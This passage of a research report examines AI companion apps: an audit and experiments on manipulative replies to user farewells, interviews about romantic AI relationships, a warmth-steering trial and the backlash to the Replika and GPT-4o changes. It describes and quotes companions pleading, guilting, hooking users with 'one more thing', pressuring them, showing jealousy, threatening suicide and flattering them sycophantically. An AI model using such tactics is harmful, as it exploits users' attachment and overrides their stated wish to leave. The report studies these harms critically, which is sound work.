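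The apps differed widely. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. With only 200 goodbyes per app, these figures could be several points off by chance. Chai's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 19%, and PolyBuzz's from about 52% to 66%. The audit therefore shows that PolyBuzz and Talkie had higher rates than the others and that Chai had a lower rate than the other four, but the sample is too small to rank PolyBuzz against Talkie, or Replika against Character.AI.

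Flourish may still sometimes send manipulative replies to goodbyes, even though none of the 200 replies was manipulative. If the true rate were 1.5%, a run of 200 without one would still happen about one time in twenty, so 1.5% is a reasonable upper bound on that rate.

Those margins account only for chance variation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters shown on the screen, so the results describe only those characters. They reached Chai and Flourish through an API, which lets other software use a service directly, and a company may give its model different instructions there than in its app. The paper's abstract calls the 1,200 messages "real farewells", but only the companions' replies were real, because GPT-4o played the user. Someone who has talked to the same character for months might get a warmer or much clingier reply than GPT-4o did.

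Press reports give other figures for the same audit. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, gives "nearly 40%", which is 37.4% rounded up. Tangermann, in *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*, gives 43%. That figure probably comes from an earlier draft of the paper, because the closing discussion still refers to "nearly half" of replies, which the results no longer support. The picture caption on Tangermann's article mistakenly applies the figure to apps, with almost half of the most popular ones using the tactics, but five of the six did. Including Flourish in the average would give 31%.

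### Do the lines keep people talking?

The audit shows that apps send such lines, but not whether they make anyone stay. To test that, the researchers built a chatbot called Jessie and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. A pop-up then told participants that the required time was over and asked them to send one of three ready-made farewells. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant to receive either a neutral goodbye or a line using one of five of the six tactics. They left out the sixth, ignoring the farewell. After Jessie's reply, participants could press a button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

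The table gives the averages after Jessie's reply, with the ratio to the neutral goodbye in brackets.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity hook ("one more thing") | 97.8 (6.1) | 3.60 (15.7) | 17.4 (7.0) |
| Restraint | 63.3 (4.0) | 1.59 (6.9) | 16.1 (6.5) |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 (3.5) | 1.46 (6.3) | 13.8 (5.6) |
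| Premature exit | 43.1 (2.7) | 0.98 (4.3) | 10.5 (4.2) |
| Plea ("I exist solely for you") | 41.7 (2.6) | 0.93 (4.0) | 9.9 (4.0) |

All five lines beat the neutral goodbye on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. De Freitas and colleagues report an increase of "up to 14x", which is consistent with the largest ratio in the table, 15.7, because the increase excludes the control group's baseline. The control group sent an average of 0.23 messages, and participants who got the hook sent 3.37 more, an increase of about 14.7 times the baseline. The paper's other headline figures, six times more words and five times longer in the chat, are also increases over the control group, and all three figures describe the hook alone. Tangermann reports that people stayed five times longer on average, but across the five lines the average stay was a little under four times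 that of the control group.

These multiples are large mainly because the control group did so little. An average of 0.23 messages means that at least 77% of the people who got a neutral goodbye wrote nothing more. In absolute terms, the hook kept people for an extra 82 seconds and the plea for an extra 26.

The hook also had an advantage that has little to do with manipulation. After "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", a participant has to write back to hear the rest, whereas Jessie's neutral goodbye didn't need a reply. People who got the hook sent many short messages, averaging about five words each, compared with roughly ten among people who got the other lines. A typical reply was "Sure what is it?" A better comparison would have been a harmless message that also needs an answer, such as "Before you go, shall I save that recipe?" Without one, the experiment can't separate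 the effect of the hook from the effect of any unfinished exchange.

### Curiosity, anger, guilt and manners

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they felt when Jessie answered their farewell, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect comes from a particular feeling it causes.

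Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time. Angry participants seem to have sent a quick rebuke and left. Curiosity helped explain the hook's effect on all three measures. The plea's effect through curiosity went in the opposite direction, and the researchers suspect that Jessie's neediness made people less interested in what it might say next. Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped explain the effects of any of the lines.

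A further experiment compared only the neutral goodbye and the hook. The researchers recruited a nationally representative US sample of 1,170 people and excluded ten who failed comprehension checks. Some participants talked to Jessie for five minutes and others for fifteen. On a 100-point scale, curiosity averaged about 68 after the hook and 50 to 52 after the neutral goodbye. Expected enjoyment stayed between 56 and 58 in every group, so the hook made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

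But in the same analysis, curiosity accounts for only six or seven extra seconds and about a quarter of an extra message. If the hook's total effect was close to the 82 seconds in the first experiment, curiosity explains less than a tenth of it. Curiosity was measured roughly, with three questions answered afterward, and rough measures tend to understate this kind of effect. Even so, most of the hook's effect remains unexplained, and people's habit of answering when someone has started to tell them something could explain much of it.

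The transcripts also suggest that politeness kept some participants talking. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back after one of the five lines. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Much of what the paper counts as engagement was therefore people trying to leave. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were blunter, and one who had received the plea wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

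The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, which suggests that it needs no relationship to build on. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that "No one should feel like they're immune to this," but the experiment found only that the hook works on average, which doesn't show that it works on everyone. The experiment didn't include a plea, so it didn't test whether pleas become more effective as people get to know a companion.

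All these results are harder to apply to real users because the participants did not decide to leave. The researchers told them to say goodbye and supplied the words. Many participants may have had nothing else to do for the next ten minutes, whereas a user who has to be up at six has a stronger reason to ignore the companion.

### What the lines cost the company

A reply that delays a user's exit may still make them more likely to quit the app. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app, in which a user said she was leaving and the companion replied. They then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a plain reply, 60 after pressure to respond, 70 after the plea and 74 after restraint. After the hook it was 43, not statistically different from the plain reply. Participants' willingness to warn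 other people about the app followed much the same pattern. Restraint and pleas also made them more inclined to say that the company deserved to be sued, though those averages stayed below 40.

The plea therefore seems to serve the company poorly. It kept people for the shortest time of the five lines and put them off more than any except restraint. The hook kept them longest, with no measurable downside for the company.

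The hook may have a downside that this experiment missed. First, the plain reply, "Okay. That's all for now", was curt enough that some readers may have disliked it, and the hook might have looked worse next to a friendlier goodbye. Second, readers never saw what came after the hook. A user who stays up to hear one more thing may well become annoyed if the companion has nothing to tell her several nights in a row.

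De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing manipulation when it takes this form, but his own data are a little more encouraging. Participants rated all five lines, including the hook, as more manipulative than the plain reply. In the announcement of an April 2026 talk on the study, De Freitas and colleagues also report that seeing manipulative intent behind a message weakens the pull of curiosity. This result is not in the preprint, and the announcement gives no figures. If the result holds up, telling users about the hook could help them resist it.

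These drawbacks also bear on whether companies designed the lines. A company that had tuned its companions to keep people from leaving, and had tested the results, would presumably use more hooks than pleas. The audit found 79 pleas and 58 hooks, which is weak evidence that the pleas arose without anyone at the companies asking for them. The evidence is weak because a company might care more about keeping a customer for a year than for another minute, and nobody has tested which kind of line is better at keeping customers that long. Tangermann infers from the lines appearing by default that the makers are trying to prolong conversations, but the makers may also not have checked the default behavior. De Freitas and colleagues leave the origin of the lines to future research.

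### Dark patterns in conversation

De Freitas and colleagues classify manipulative farewells as a dark pattern, a term designers first applied to websites and apps. One example is confirmshaming, where the button for declining a discount has a label such as "No thanks, I prefer to pay full price". Chen and Hiniker treat confirmshaming as a precursor to the tactics companions use. A related tactic uses an on-screen character to press the user to do something, as when a cartoon animal looks sad until a child buys it a hat.

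Definitions of "dark pattern" vary in breadth. Michal Luria, who studies dark patterns in chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, described them to Karpas as any interaction that steers the user in a direction that puts the company's interest first. Taken literally, that would include an honest advertisement for a paid plan. A narrower definition covers only designs that work against the user's intention, which can be hard to know. Someone who chats until two in the morning may be doing exactly what she wants. When a user says goodbye, however, her intention is clear because she has just stated it.

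Dark patterns are harder to police in conversation than in a fixed interface because a companion's replies vary. One screenshot is enough to document a button that shames users, since everyone sees the same text. But a companion may plead with a user who says goodbye one day and wish them well the next, and the company can truthfully say that its staff wrote neither reply. An outsider has to sample hundreds of replies, as the audit did, and can then report only how often manipulative ones occur.

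People also feel they should answer a question and end a conversation kindly, obligations they don't feel when clicking a button. Some participants showed this courtesy to a chatbot they had talked to for 15 minutes. Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that they act in the product's interest instead of their own. The term covers much more than farewells. For example, it would include a companion that starts a quarrel so that the user comes back the next day to make up.

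### Sixteen romances

Chen and Hiniker arrived at this idea by interviewing 16 people, for about an hour each, about relationships that had lasted from a month to two years. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, in response to prompts such as a bedtime conversation or something the couple had done together. The participants came from seven countries and had used 14 products in total. Six had a romance with an assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

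The researchers sorted the companions' behaviour into three groups. In the first, which they call manufactured intimacy, the companion pushes the relationship forward or acts as though it shared the user's world. For one woman, who used Claude and Gemini, the relationship became romantic after the AI ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Another woman, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant and later said it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew it had made this up but still felt less alone.

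Not all of this is obviously bad. The invented business trip comforted someone who was not deceived by it. A participant with autism valued a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have had the same trouble with his family, and he thought the app was worth the $40 he paid. The complaint is stronger when a companion insists that it is real, as one did when it told its user that its existence "was simply the truth".

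The second group, fostering co-dependency, is closest to the pleading farewells. A man told his ChatGPT-based companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and each time he doubted it and she had to swear it was true. She suspected that some of his messages were the platform nudging her to chat, but she also reasoned that he might experience time only through their conversations, and so might need company more than she did.

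A Replika user decided to delete the app after an exam because she no longer needed the support. She said her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything." When she logged in again several years later to look up old chats for the study, the companion greeted her by saying how much it had missed her.

This group also includes subtler behaviour. When the same user said she would like to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that it might be good for her and added that until then, "you always have me." Many companions ended each message with another question. The researchers call this endless coaxing and observe that loving partners don't do it. That seems a little harsh, since assistants also ask follow-up questions when helping with a spreadsheet, but the habit becomes a problem when the user has clearly finished. After one man told his companion that her words had made him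 feel better, she asked him to describe exactly how the relief felt.

The third group consists of boundary violations. A Character.AI companion acted so jealous of a user's real boyfriend that the user began calling him "my boy best friend". When she travelled to see him, it sent phone notifications asking why she was with someone else. Two women complained that their companions kept turning conversations sexual after being asked to stop. The woman whose companion threatened suicide was afraid to try another.

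Some companions also started arguments. One woman's AI boyfriend would act angry and block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay. This is the study's clearest link between a companion's behaviour and its maker's income, but it rests on the woman's account, and nobody from the company has confirmed that the arguments were deliberate.

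Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users." Their evidence shows what companions wrote, but not whether companies designed them to write it. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a novel who had a mental illness, so its possessiveness may have come from the book. The company is still responsible for letting a character make such threats, but that is a failure to prevent harm rather than a plan to keep customers. Similar behaviour from ChatGPT is also some evidence against a plan specific to companion apps, since an assistant's maker earns less directly from long conversations.

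The interviews describe in some detail what it is like when a companion tries to keep a user from leaving, but 16 people are too few to show how common this is. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, one suicide threat among them would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from well under 1% to about 30%. The sample was not random, since the researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and participants chose which parts of their chats to share. The researchers also read the material with deceptive design in mind, so they were more likely to notice a companion clinging to a user than one letting a user go without fuss.

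The interviews cover longer relationships than the experiments. Jessie's users had no history with it, and guilt did not make them stay. But several of the 16 interviewees described feeling responsible for a companion they had known for months. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports similar feelings on a Replika forum, quoting users' "guilt and shame" at "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. All of these people had strong bonds and chose to talk about them, so their accounts cannot show that guilt makes the average long-term user stay. They do suggest that fifteen minutes with Jessie may not show how guilt affects people in longer relationships.

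Pleading may also make an ending harder to get over. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed online communities of companion users and found that people reached closure more easily when they ended the relationship themselves and the ending was clearly final. A companion that begs to stay, or that greets a former user years later as if no time had passed, makes the ending seem less final than the user intended.

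### Caregiving capture

De Freitas has proposed an explanation, which this report calls caregiving capture, for why simulated need might keep people from leaving. It starts from attachment theory, the psychology of close bonds, which distinguishes the urge to seek comfort when distressed from the urge to comfort someone else in distress. A companion usually appeals to the first urge, but when it says that it will be lonely, it also appeals to the second. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also walks away from someone who seems to need her.

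Simulated need can work with very little technology. The Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy, was a pet made of a few pixels on an egg-shaped keyring. It died if its owner did not feed it, and children and adults became devoted to it. Karpas connects it to the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who argued in the 1990s that such machines press people's "evolutionary buttons" whether or not the machines understand anything.

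De Freitas writes that AI companions "uniquely" engage the caregiving urge, but in his own comparison of attachment figures, pets and other people engage it too. The difference is that a dog is hungry whether or not its owner is at home, while a companion's distress may appear only in the message it sends when the user tries to leave. De Freitas recommends that companies remove this distress, which they can do without making the companion less available or kind. Companies could even write the need out of the story. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that companion apps could imitate the ending of some Tamagotchis, which found a partner and left home after being well cared for.

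So far, there is little experimental support for caregiving capture. The plea was the least effective of the five lines, guilt did not explain its effect, and about a fifth of those who answered it were hostile. De Freitas can reply that nobody feels responsible for a stranger, and two predictions from his account would test this reply.

First, a plea should hold people longer when they are more attached to the companion. Researchers could test this by having some participants talk every day to a companion that remembers them and confides in them, while others talk to one that does neither. Everyone would then say goodbye and receive a plea, a hook or a neutral reply. If the stronger bond increased the plea's effect more than the hook's, that would support caregiving capture, because the hook appeals to curiosity and expresses no need. If attachment made no difference to the plea, that would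 be evidence against the account. Because the study would deliberately build attachment and then have the companion plead with some participants to stay, an ethics committee might reasonably ask for a gentle plea and a full explanation afterwards.

Some researchers worry that companions replace human contact by satisfying the user's need for company. De Freitas suggests that users may also give the companion care they would otherwise have given to other people. If so, the second prediction is that feeling responsible for the companion should help explain why heavy users see less of friends and family, even after allowing for the comfort it gives them. He thinks adolescents and older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible. No one has tested this prediction either, and a survey alone could not settle it, because people who already have few others to look after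 may be the most inclined to look after a chatbot.

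## Warmth, memory and interface features that build attachment

Companion products have several features that may help users form the attachment that a companion's pleas can later play on, and assistants share some of these features. Boine, who signed up to Replika to try it, told Scientific American that companion firms use techniques that behavioural research shows can increase addiction to technology. That is plausible, but researchers have tested few of these features separately.

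| Feature | Product example | Feeling it works on | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated emotion and self-disclosure | A companion that told an autistic user it was autistic too | Closeness, being understood | Tested, as a bundle |
| Memory of past chats | Chai's stored conversations | Being known, a shared past | Tested |
| Voice | Replika's voice calls | The sense that someone is there | Tested against text |
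| Avatar | Replika's customisable figure | Attraction, pride in one's creation | Described only |
| Unprompted messages | Character.AI's phone notifications | Being missed, guilt | Described only |
| Levels or affection scores | Ani, in xAI's Grok app | Progress, approval | Described only |
| Intimacy behind a paywall | Replika's "partner" and "spouse" settings | Romantic desire, commitment | Correlation only |

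Friends often grow closer by sharing secrets, so a companion that volunteers a secret invites one in return. Memory lets the user and the companion refer back to earlier conversations. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Chai experimentally limited the visible chat history to the most recent 14 days, users objected, saying they returned to old conversations to continue them.

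Replika sells voice calls, virtual reality and changes to the companion's appearance. OpenAI and MIT's trial compared voice with text, but there seems to be no comparable experiment on avatars. Character.AI lets users write a character's personality or choose a character from the catalogue. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 discussions on the app's Reddit forum and described users as both performers and directors. The emotional outcomes that users reported included attachment and embarrassment. Users who have written a character may feel that no other character could replace it, though forum posts cannot show whether the writing made them attached or the attachment made them keep writing.

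Unprompted messages reach users while they are doing something else. The jealous notifications from one Character.AI companion are an extreme case, and a cheerful "good morning" is probably more typical. Ani, an animated character that xAI launched in 2025, had an affection score that rose when the user pleased her, and higher levels unlocked more intimate content. Such a score gives users a target, much as Uber's messages did for its drivers.

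Replika's basic chat is free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a subscription, then $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, let users set the relationship to friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. The app described the spouse option as a chance to "exchange vows and roleplay married life". *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that companions exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. People also pay dating sites and therapists, so charging for help with loneliness is not objectionable in itself. The complaint is stronger when someone grows attached to a free companion and the company then charges for the next stage of the relationship. Romantic users and lifetime subscribers reported feeling closer to their Replikas than other users did, but people who already felt close would also be the most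 likely to pay.

### A trial that varied the dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues tested simulated emotion, self-disclosure and memory. The 2,028 UK adults who had answered their survey about AI companionship then talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to it once and answered follow-up questions a month later.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and controlled its warmth with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it revises layer by layer before choosing the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length that researchers add to the model's numbers at one layer. To train theirs, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Training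 adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

If *h* stands for the model's own numbers at that layer and *v* for the vector, the steered model continues its work with

*h* + λ*v*

where λ (lambda) is a multiplier that sets the dose. At +1 the model receives one full copy of the vector. It then jokes, expresses feelings, claims experiences of its own, confides in the user and shows that it is invested in them. At +0.5 it receives half a copy, at 0 it behaves as Meta released it, and at −1 the researchers subtract a full copy, which makes it formal and distant.

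The researchers steered the model rather than taking the simpler option of an instruction such as "be warm", because participants could have undone an instruction by asking the AI to behave differently. In simulated conversations, users made such requests halfway through. Models given written instructions about style shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Unsteered Llama changed as easily as the instructed models, so the main analysis leaves out the zero dose and compares the two positive doses of steering with the two negative ones.

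The vector changed both the model's warmth and its sycophancy, which is its tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trials stayed between −1 and +1, where the difference was presumably smaller, but participants who got a warmer AI probably also got a more agreeable one. Some of the effects described below may therefore come from agreement rather than warmth.

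The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their health, career, relationships and similar matters, and the other half to debate UK policy. Separately, they gave a random half an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the other half an AI that started each day without them.

The table shows the relationship-seeking models' average ratings minus those of the relationship-avoiding models, on scales from 0 to 100.

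| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Perceived understanding | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, around +0.5, and were lower at +1. The researchers compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A simpler explanation is that most people dislike gushing, whether it comes from an AI or a person.

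Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a multiplier of 0.28. They call this closest to the dose with the greatest effect, 0.5, but it is only slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0, the next nearest dose they tested.

Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants rated the AI's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 when it had their summaries and 33 when it did not. Memory made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, but no more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no effect on health. Among participants whose AI had no memory, relationship-seeking models still scored 13 points higher for apparent memory. However, a month of short chats gives an AI little to remember, while the Chai users who wanted their old conversations back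 may have had years of them.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually occur together, but a long-term smoker may get little pleasure from cigarettes and still crave the next one.

The distinction matters for companions because a company can easily see that users come back and may take this as proof that they enjoy the product. It also matters for training because developers often tune models on people's ratings of single conversations. If users' enjoyment fades while their desire to return remains, those ratings will favour a style that users would not choose after a month of it.

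Participants' liking for the relationship-seeking models faded. In the first session, they rated these models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Boredom with the relationship-seeking models explains only about half of the narrowing. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19, so people were also getting used to them.

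Wanting is harder to measure. The trial mainly measured it by how far participants agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week. This sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions of the AI, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, along with a pleasant job that paid £12 an hour. Losing the job could have made some of them sad whatever they thought of the AI, but it cannot explain the 6-point difference between warm and cold versions, because everyone was losing it.

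The researchers acknowledge that enjoyment also fades while attachment deepens in many good marriages. They argue that this case differs because participants' sense that the AI understood them declined too, by 1.7 points a week, and declined faster with the warmer models. One would expect that sense to grow in a good marriage.

Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness rose or fell. Both rose in 45% of participants and fell in 18%, while 14% came to like the AI more without growing sadder at the end of the week. The remaining 23% liked the AI less but grew sadder, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking AI rather than a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person fell into this last group. The effect was one extra person in every 11 among those who discussed personal matters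 with a relationship-seeking AI, compared with those who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone with large changes. The trial also fixed how often people talked to the AI, so it could not show whether they would have sought it out increasingly often, as "wanting" should lead them to do. It does show that a warmer AI made it more common for people's pleasure to fall while their reluctance to part rose.

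Single conversations had no such lasting effects. A month later, people who had talked to a warm AI were no more interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University group whose approach fits this result, since it treats attachment to assistants as developing over repeated conversations. The group is reading court documents to see how such relationships develop. The documents contain details that would otherwise be private, but they cover only relationships that allegedly ended in harm.

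### The final goodbye and the health measures

At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or say goodbye to the AI first. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% chose to do it. Among people who had only a single conversation, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. The difference suggests that something more than politeness developed over the month, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study.

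People said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, but the rate was also raised with the coldest, so the warm and cold versions did not differ overall. Saying goodbye to the coldest AI made 16% of people feel worse about it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others.

The researchers used standard questionnaires to measure depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on either. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, and the margin of error excludes a benefit or harm larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. An effect of that size would rarely be noticeable in someone's life.

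Participants felt slightly better right after talking to a warm AI than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the weeks.

The subject of the conversations made more difference than the warmth. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The policy group did better than people who had talked to the AI only once, and the personal group did no worse. The researchers therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed out on a benefit but were not harmed. Talking about one's troubles every day may keep attention on them, and debating policy may be enjoyable. This last comparison was again not randomised.

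These results don't show that companions in general have no effect on health, because the randomised comparison was between warmer and colder AI, and every group used AI. Participants also had only about three hours of conversation, in twenty sessions of up to ten minutes, while Character.AI users often spend up to two hours a day with their characters, according to Ma and colleagues. The model used, Llama-3.1, is far weaker than today's models, and the sample, drawn from the general public, included few people in crisis.

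A month of using relationship-seeking AI also raised participants' ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points and of how likely it is to be conscious by 5 points. A user who thinks her companion may have feelings has more reason to feel guilty about leaving it.

### Whether these bonds are attachment

Psychologists use "attachment" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, for a kind of bond they first described between infants and their caregivers. Its four markers can be seen in a toddler at a playground, who keeps his mother in sight (proximity maintenance), cries if she leaves (separation distress), runs to her for comfort when he falls (safe haven), and has the confidence to climb higher when he knows she is there (secure base). De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four.

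As evidence of closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to it daily, some before bed or with the app open while they worked. He also cites a survey he ran with Castelo and others, in which 101 people from Replika's Reddit forums rated their relationships. They felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member ranked higher. ChatGPT users who answered similar questions ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

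De Freitas's evidence for separation distress comes from reactions to product changes and a second survey, in which 120 Replika users imagined various things permanently ceasing to exist. They rated their expected mourning at 64 out of 100 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika, so the extra mourning seems to be more than annoyance at losing a useful product.

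The evidence for comfort includes a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. For the secure base, he cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university, and a finding that 18% of American teenagers practise social interaction on companions. He calls the secure base the most tentative of the four markers.

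De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper" attachment objects because they respond, seem to understand, approve and are always available, while other targets of attachment have these qualities only in part. A dog, for example, is available and does not judge but cannot discuss a bad day, and a friend can discuss it but is not always available.

The case is weaker than this list suggests. De Freitas draws the four markers from studies of different people, and none of those studies shows the same users displaying all four. Each marker also has a more ordinary explanation. For example, people keep their phones within reach all day, and many turn to music or a hot bath for comfort. Both surveys recruited from Replika's online communities, and the company's chief executive helped publicise the second. Participants in the first felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands,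 which the researchers take as a sign that these users may be unusually reclusive.

*Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines a user's bond with an AI as one-way and non-reciprocal. De Freitas lists reciprocity among a companion's distinctive features, but he means that it responds to what the user says. A companion can do that without caring about the user, so the two accounts are compatible. There is evidence only for reciprocity in De Freitas's weaker sense.

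Other researchers describe heavy use as addiction instead. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia suggest chatbots are fuelling addiction by granting almost any request, and that design may be partly to blame. But chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis, as the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out, and many studies have adapted their criteria from work on gaming or social media. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires may mix emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who would struggle to work without an assistant could score highly on such a test without being emotionally attached to it.

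People's reactions to losing a companion can be interpreted as signs of addiction or of attachment. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the anger and grief that followed a change at Replika to withdrawal, while conceding that it is not clinically diagnosable. De Freitas interprets much the same reactions as separation distress. Distress after a loss is not enough to establish addiction, since people also grieve when a spouse dies. To distinguish addiction from attachment, researchers would need to know whether people's use was out of control and harming their lives before the loss, and posts written afterwards seldom include that information.

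The evidence shows that some users feel close to a companion, seek comfort from it and expect to grieve for it. It does not establish attachment in the full psychological sense or a behavioural addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, uses attachment theory to explain such bonds but also finds that no clinical disorder has been established.

It would be especially informative to test whether people attached to an AI companion will accept a substitute, since a toddler who wants his mother won't settle for an equally kind stranger. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* centres its proposal on this resistance to substitution. It identifies the problem as a repeated inability to adapt when one particular AI relationship changes, rather than a strong bond in itself, and presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome.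 Companies have already run a crude version of the test by replacing one AI with another.

### When a company changes the companion

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for everyone, without telling users beforehand. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

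De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February of that year. Software that classifies the tone of a text found about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. Part of the increase in negative posts came from people posting far more overall, but the share of negative posts also rose by about 11 percentage points. That share did not rise at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023.

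The change clearly upset people on the forums. The paper also concludes that it damaged users' mental health, but this is less certain. The software classified the tone of posts, not the mental health of the people who wrote them, and distressed users had more reason to post than contented ones. Some of the anger was about money, since erotic role-play was a paid feature and users discussed refunds.

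The researchers attribute the grief to a loss of identity, since users felt that their original companion had gone even though the app still worked. They cite earlier studies in which people judged whether someone was still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memory. On this account, a companion would be more likely to seem like somebody else if it turned cold than if it forgot last week's chat. Replika's companions had begun to turn their users down, as well as losing an ability. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) adds that users are most likely to feel their original companion has gone when an update changes several of its characteristic features at once.

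The same thing happened with an assistant in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed users' access to GPT-4o. Some users described the old model as a friend and its removal as a personal loss. De Freitas reports a comparison of Reddit posts about the two events. Both drew a backlash, but posts about the Replika change expressed more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion altogether. After both changes, signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version were more common among users who had written about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

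Some users rejected a newer and more capable model and wanted GPT-4o back, which supports the idea that some people cannot simply switch. But not all of those who wanted it back were grieving. Do and colleagues note that research on the campaign to keep GPT-4o found that people also depended on it for practical tasks. Someone whose prompts stop working has good reason to complain even without being attached to the model.

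### Thirty disruptions

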